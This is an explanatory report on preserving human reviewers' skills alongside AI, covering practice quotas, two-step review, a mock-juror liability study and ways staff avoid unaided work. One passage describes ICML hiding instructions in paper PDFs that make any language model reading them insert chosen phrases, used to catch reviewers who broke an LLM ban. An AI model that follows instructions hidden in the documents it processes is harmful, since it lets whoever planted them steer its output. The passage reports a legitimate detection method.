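The modelled organisation keeps all of its routine practice with the weakest of three automated checkers, 31% with the middle one and none with the strongest. When the strongest checker fails, reviewers initially catch 21.5% of errors. That share rises to 36% after one period of rebuilding, 63% after five and 72% after ten, so the damage is concentrated at the start of the failure.

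Nobody has measured a real organisation doing this, and the modelled result depends on the assumption that AI substitutes for human skill. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and an organisation using such a tool might keep more manual practice.

In the model, cutting practice makes sense for an organisation that cares only about its average results. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. During failures alone, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. A hospital that has to treat patients safely when the system is down might not accept this trade, and would need a minimum standard for those days as well. In the model, requiring the organisation to catch at least half of all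 errors during any failure raises its costs by about 15% with the strongest checker and does not raise them with the other two.

An organisation has a stronger incentive to cut practice when others bear the harm from missed errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears all of that harm catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails, while one that bears 30% catches 23%. Managers whose customers would bear most of the harm are therefore poorly placed to decide how much practice is enough.

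### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

Singh and colleagues instead model how to divide practice among workers. The firm in their model has an AI that outperforms all of these workers but sometimes fails. Keeping a worker actively involved lowers output today but builds the worker's skill for the next time the AI fails.

If workers cannot change jobs, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, so each hour of practice builds more skill, and the resulting rise in their wages is smaller. The firm aims for just enough skill to handle a failure. It involves weak workers fully and middling ones just enough to reach that target. The best workers get no practice as long as they would stay above the target without it.

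If workers can change jobs, the pattern may reverse. Pay for similar jobs is the same everywhere in the model, so firms compete by offering work that builds skill. Highly skilled workers value such work most because additional skill raises their future wages most. A firm may then give more practice to its best people to attract and keep them. But if workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility reduces practice, because another employer may benefit from any skill the firm builds.

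In the model, a more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. Workers learn by staying involved and by taking over when the AI fails, so rarer failures mean less learning. With the values from one of the paper's examples, 57% of the work has to pass through a worker to keep skill steady when the AI fails 45% of the time. By the same formula, that share rises to 92% when the AI fails only 5% of the time. If an office withholds the AI output, its reviewers get unaided practice regardless of how often the AI fails.

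Like Gan and Gan's paper, this one derives what a profit-seeking firm would do under its assumptions rather than measuring what firms do. An important assumption for AI-assisted review is that every worker whose practice is at issue is less productive than the AI, so involving them can only lower output while the AI is working. In a real office, though, a good reviewer may catch mistakes that the AI makes even when it is working normally. Letting the best reviewers' skill decline to an adequate level could then make the office less accurate every week, even if the AI never went down.

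## What the rules cost and how staff get round them

Keeping reviewers in practice takes extra time and leads to extra errors. Under one-step review, the ten reviewers in the invented office spend 4,000 minutes a week on 1,000 cases and make 50 errors. What each rule adds to those figures is fairly easy to calculate on paper, but it is harder to make sure that staff do the scheduled unaided work, because they have several ways to avoid it.

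### The weekly budget

A case takes six minutes to review without AI instead of four. A 10% quota of unaided cases covers 100 cases a week, so it adds 200 minutes, or 5%, to the week's review time. Reviewers get ten of those cases wrong instead of five, which raises the week's errors from 50 to 55. Keeping one reviewer in ten on rotation without AI adds the same time and errors, because that person also decides 100 cases unaided.

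The two rules distribute the extra time differently, though. Under a quota, each reviewer works 20 minutes longer a week. Under rotation, the reviewer whose turn it is to work without the AI needs 600 minutes for a normal caseload instead of 400. If the manager holds that reviewer to 400 minutes and gives the leftover cases to colleagues who have the AI, the reviewer decides only 67 cases alone. The share of cases decided without the AI is then less than 7%, instead of the scheduled 10%.

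A later AI check might take another 100 minutes, bringing the total to 300 (7.5%). If the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers', the check finds about 14 disagreements in 100 cases. The extra 100 minutes therefore allow about seven minutes for each disagreement, which is enough for a second reviewer to decide the case from scratch.

How many errors the check removes depends on how often people revise their answers. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, veterinary radiologists changed theirs in only 5% of disagreements. At that rate, the check would remove about a quarter of an error a week, which is hardly worth 100 minutes. At the rates in *Beyond AI advice*, the first reviewer would reduce the ten errors on unaided cases to 7.7, and a second reviewer would reduce them to 5.6.

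| Way of working | Minutes a week | Added time | Errors a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step review of every case | 4,000 | none | 50 |
| 10% quota, or one reviewer in ten on rotation | 4,200 | 5% | 55 |
| The same with a later AI check | 4,300 | 7.5% | 51 to 55 |
| Two-step review of every case | 7,000 | 75% | about 77 |

Two-step review adds three minutes to each of the 1,000 cases. The total, 3,000 minutes, is as much time as seven and a half of the office's reviewers now spend on cases. The estimate of 77 errors again depends on the assumption that reviewers handle disagreements as people did in *Beyond AI advice*.

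### If judging first is quicker than assumed

The three extra minutes are a guess, and experiments have measured much smaller differences. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 9% longer when they judged first, or 15% longer if those who didn't follow the instructions are excluded. The veterinary radiologists' average time was the same either way, though the median was 9% longer for those who judged first. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes the earlier evidence on response times as mixed.

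Adding 15% to a four-minute case comes to 600 minutes a week, and adding 9% comes to 360. Two-step review would then take between slightly more and twice as much extra time as a quota with a later check, instead of ten times as much. It would take less time than a plain quota, and so the least of the three rules, if it added less than 12 seconds per case. An office that now approves cases with a click should still expect it to add closer to three minutes per case.

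The ranking also changes if the office compares the time added per judgment made without AI. Two-step review produces 1,000 first judgments a week. Even on the pessimistic assumption, each adds three minutes, the same as a case in a checked quota. At 9%, each adds about 22 seconds. Two-step review could therefore give reviewers practice for little extra time, as long as they try as hard on a first entry as on a final decision. It still leads to more errors than any other rule.

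The quota's effect on reviewers' time is also uncertain. Reviewers at Anoki, the video-ad company, were 1.2 minutes faster per case without the AI output, and at that rate a quota of 100 cases a week would save two hours.

*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* notes that detection software for lung screening improved sensitivity in many studies when used as a second reader, after the radiologist had judged the scan alone, yet hospitals did not universally adopt it. The paper suggests that radiologists' need to read each scan twice may explain this, and says it led to interest in showing the software's marks from the start. An office that finds two-step review slow will also be tempted to show reviewers the AI output from the start.

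### How jurors see a radiologist who overrules the AI

Employers also have to think about lawsuits. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Bernstein, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 282 people judged an invented malpractice case. In the case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and the AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives a drug that worsens the bleed and causes permanent brain damage.

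Among mock jurors, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI output. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI output and again afterwards, which is close to the figure for a radiologist who used no AI, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

The second radiologist both judged first and looked twice, so the experiment can't show which of these impressed participants. It was also limited to an online questionnaire about a single case in which the AI was right. Nobody knows whether judging first would help a radiologist if the AI had also missed the bleed.

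Still, a difference of 22 percentage points is large enough for an employer to take seriously. In two-step review, the time-stamped first entry is evidence that the reviewer formed an independent opinion before overruling the AI, a benefit the weekly budget leaves out. A quota of cases handled without AI produces a similar record if the AI checks them later. Without that check, the quota is riskier, because the patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital had switched off a tool that would have caught the bleed. The experiment did not test how jurors would react to that argument.

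The protection is partial, since more than half of the mock jurors still sided with the patient. The record could also hurt the employer, for example if it showed that a reviewer was right at first and then switched to a wrong AI answer.

One-step review has its own legal drawback. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. An employer that wants independent judgment should avoid a workflow that makes disagreement look like negligence.

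### Careless first entries

A first entry saved after four seconds would not impress a jury, and it would give the reviewer no practice either.

Research on double inspection by people suggests that reviewers can stay careful even when they know a second answer is coming. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, there was no sign that either slackened, and people in teams searched for longer than people working alone. Second inspectors who could see the marks searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors. Cymek also describes an earlier study in which inspectors who expected someone to check after them found as many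 flaws as people who worked alone.

These results are reassuring about the first person in line, but they come from short experiments with human partners. A reviewer in two-step review can also revise their answer, unlike an inspector whose colleague will check the image later. The results also support hiding the AI output and the first decision from the second reviewer in a later AI check.

The clearest sign of careless first entries is that a reviewer makes them much faster than they decide unaided cases of the same kind. If unaided cases take six minutes and first entries take one, the reviewer is probably not doing the same work. Reviewers who know about this measure can leave a case open while they do something else, so the office needs a second measure.

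A second sign is the share of first entries that the reviewer later changes. In the invented office, reviewers who make a real effort and treat disagreements like the people in *Beyond AI advice* would change about 4% of them. A careless reviewer who gets 20% of first entries wrong and then always adopts the AI's answer would change 23%. A rise of this size could also come from innocent causes, such as a run of hard cases or a new AI system that people trust more, but it is hard to explain in these ways when the reviewer's times are also very short. A low share proves little by itself. The veterinary radiologists changed fewer than 1% of their answers, seemingly because they trusted their own reading.

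People also depart from a procedure without meaning to cheat. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 70 physicians departed from the protocol, and all six were among the 43 who judged first. If the order made no difference, the chance of this would be about 5%. The paper's examples, such as failing to start a new chat for each case, are slips in handling the AI rather than attempts to see its answer early. These departures happened even though the physicians were paid and worked in one-hour sessions of at most five people, with a live demonstration and a facilitator on call. An office with no facilitator should expect more departures unless its software enforces the order.

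### Private use of other AI tools

An office can hide its own AI output on an unaided case, but reviewers may use another AI on their phones. The best evidence on how often people do this comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026 it banned some reviewers from using large language models and allowed others limited use. It did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy.

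*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked whether reviewers kept to the ban. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to write both by accident. The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban, 51 of whom had broken it in more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by people who broke the ban.

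The 795 were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI. The rate among those who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. The trap also caught only people who gave the PDF to a model and copied the result with little editing, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so the true number of violations was probably much larger. These reviewers broke the ban even though they had chosen it or said they could accept it, and many had a paper of their own at stake.

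An office could plant similar phrases in old cases that it uses as tests, though it should not put hidden text into customers' real files. It can also check how often signed unaided decisions differ from the saved AI output. In the invented office, honest reviewers would differ from the AI on 14% of cases. Reviewers who secretly copied a different AI that was as accurate as the office's would differ on about 9.5% if the two systems' errors were independent, and on fewer if they made the same mistakes. Detecting that drop takes more than 400 cases, which is most of a year's quota for one reviewer. A supervised test on a computer without internet access is quicker. If someone does much worse on that test than on the weekly quota, the manager has a reason to ask why.

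### Exemptions that swallow the quota

Some reviewers will openly avoid unaided work by finding reasons why a particular case should not count. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. From August 2025 it paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to list their upcoming tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

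Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if the random draw had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was unreliable, partly because the missing tasks were probably those on which AI would have helped most.

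Staff can't use the first of these workarounds if the office draws cases only after a reviewer has received them. The office still needs some exemptions, at least for emergencies, and they can multiply. Suppose, as before, that half of the cases are hard, and that reviewers working alone get 16% of the hard ones and 4% of the easy ones wrong. If they obtain exemptions for half of the hard cases, 75 of the 100 drawn cases remain and the recorded error rate falls from 10% to 8%. The recorded rate then improves without reviewers getting any better, and they have had less practice on the cases where they need it most.

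The office should count every case the computer selects for review without AI, including those later exempted, reassigned or left open. It should track the share of these cases that the original reviewer decided without AI within the usual time. It should also break exemptions down by reviewer and by type of case. If one reviewer has four times as many exemptions as colleagues with similar work, the manager should read a few of the reasons given.

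### Turns that slip when queues grow

A manager with a backlog can save time immediately by cancelling the next turn without AI, but not much. In a week with 1,200 cases instead of 1,000, one-step review takes 800 minutes more than usual, and cancelling the turn saves only 240.

The effect on practice is larger. A reviewer who works without AI one week in ten and misses a turn goes 19 weeks between turns instead of nine. In the simple model of skill, which assumes a loss of 5% a week, that reviewer's skill falls to 94 units before the next turn instead of 157. Shortening a turn would do less damage than cancelling it.

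Annual figures can hide this. An office could do 2% of its work unaided in its 13 busiest weeks and just under 13% in the others, and its average weekly rate would still be 10%. An office can check for this by reporting the busiest weeks separately, along with each reviewer's longest gap between turns at unaided work. Without such records, it is like the US aviation regulator, which encouraged manual flying but could not tell auditors how often pilots did it.

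### Company AI-free days

Many of the AI-free days that companies have announced are too recent or too informal to have records of this kind. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports a survey of 70 senior executives for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on such matters. Half said they were already seeing skills decline in their organisations. Only one company in ten had a strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with the decline, and a third had not explicitly discussed it.

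Goel and colleagues describe an Indian bank and a US telecommunications company that set aside time without AI. Martin has separately advised people to take a week off AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). The website No AI Fridays promotes a weekly break from AI for programmers and lists one participating company, HTMX, whose chief executive runs the site.

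| Practice | Most working time it could cover | What people do without AI |
|---|---|---|
| HTMX, every Friday | 20% | their ordinary programming |
| Martin's advice, one week a quarter | 8% | their ordinary job |
| Indian bank, first Friday of each month | 5% | case studies, design exercises, team discussions and briefings |
| US telecommunications company, three days a year | 1% | build working prototypes |

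None of these sources reports a test of anyone's skill before and after. The bank's sessions and the telecommunications company's event may be worthwhile, but they don't make people decide their usual cases alone. *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* (Lubnina, 2026) reports that Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles. These are even further from daily work, and getting better at them would not necessarily make a loan officer better at judging loans.

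HTMX's policy of writing code by hand on Fridays comes closest to the rules for reviewers. In the invented office, a weekly day without AI would add 400 minutes and about ten errors, twice as much as the 10% quota would. The site recommends running automated code-review tools on Friday's code so that people can learn from the feedback, which is close to a later AI check. But people can easily get round a fixed day by finishing the hard tasks on Thursday or leaving them until Monday. The developers in METR's experiment held tasks back even though they were paid to take part. An office with a fixed AI-free day should compare that day's mix of cases with the rest of the week's, or have a computer choose the day.

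Shell has adopted something like two-step review for junior staff, who must frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. Goel and colleagues say early results include better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work. They give no figures and mention no comparison group, so juniors may have made some of this progress anyway.

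The software company ServiceNow publishes figures on the use of its training programme. Dunham (2026), in *ServiceNow's 'mind gym' gives employees a workout in critical thinking*, reports that its managers spent more than 1,500 hours in one quarter practising difficult conversations, and that about 93% came back. These figures do not show whether the managers' skills improved. The managers also practised with an AI version of an employee, so this part of the programme is not AI-free.
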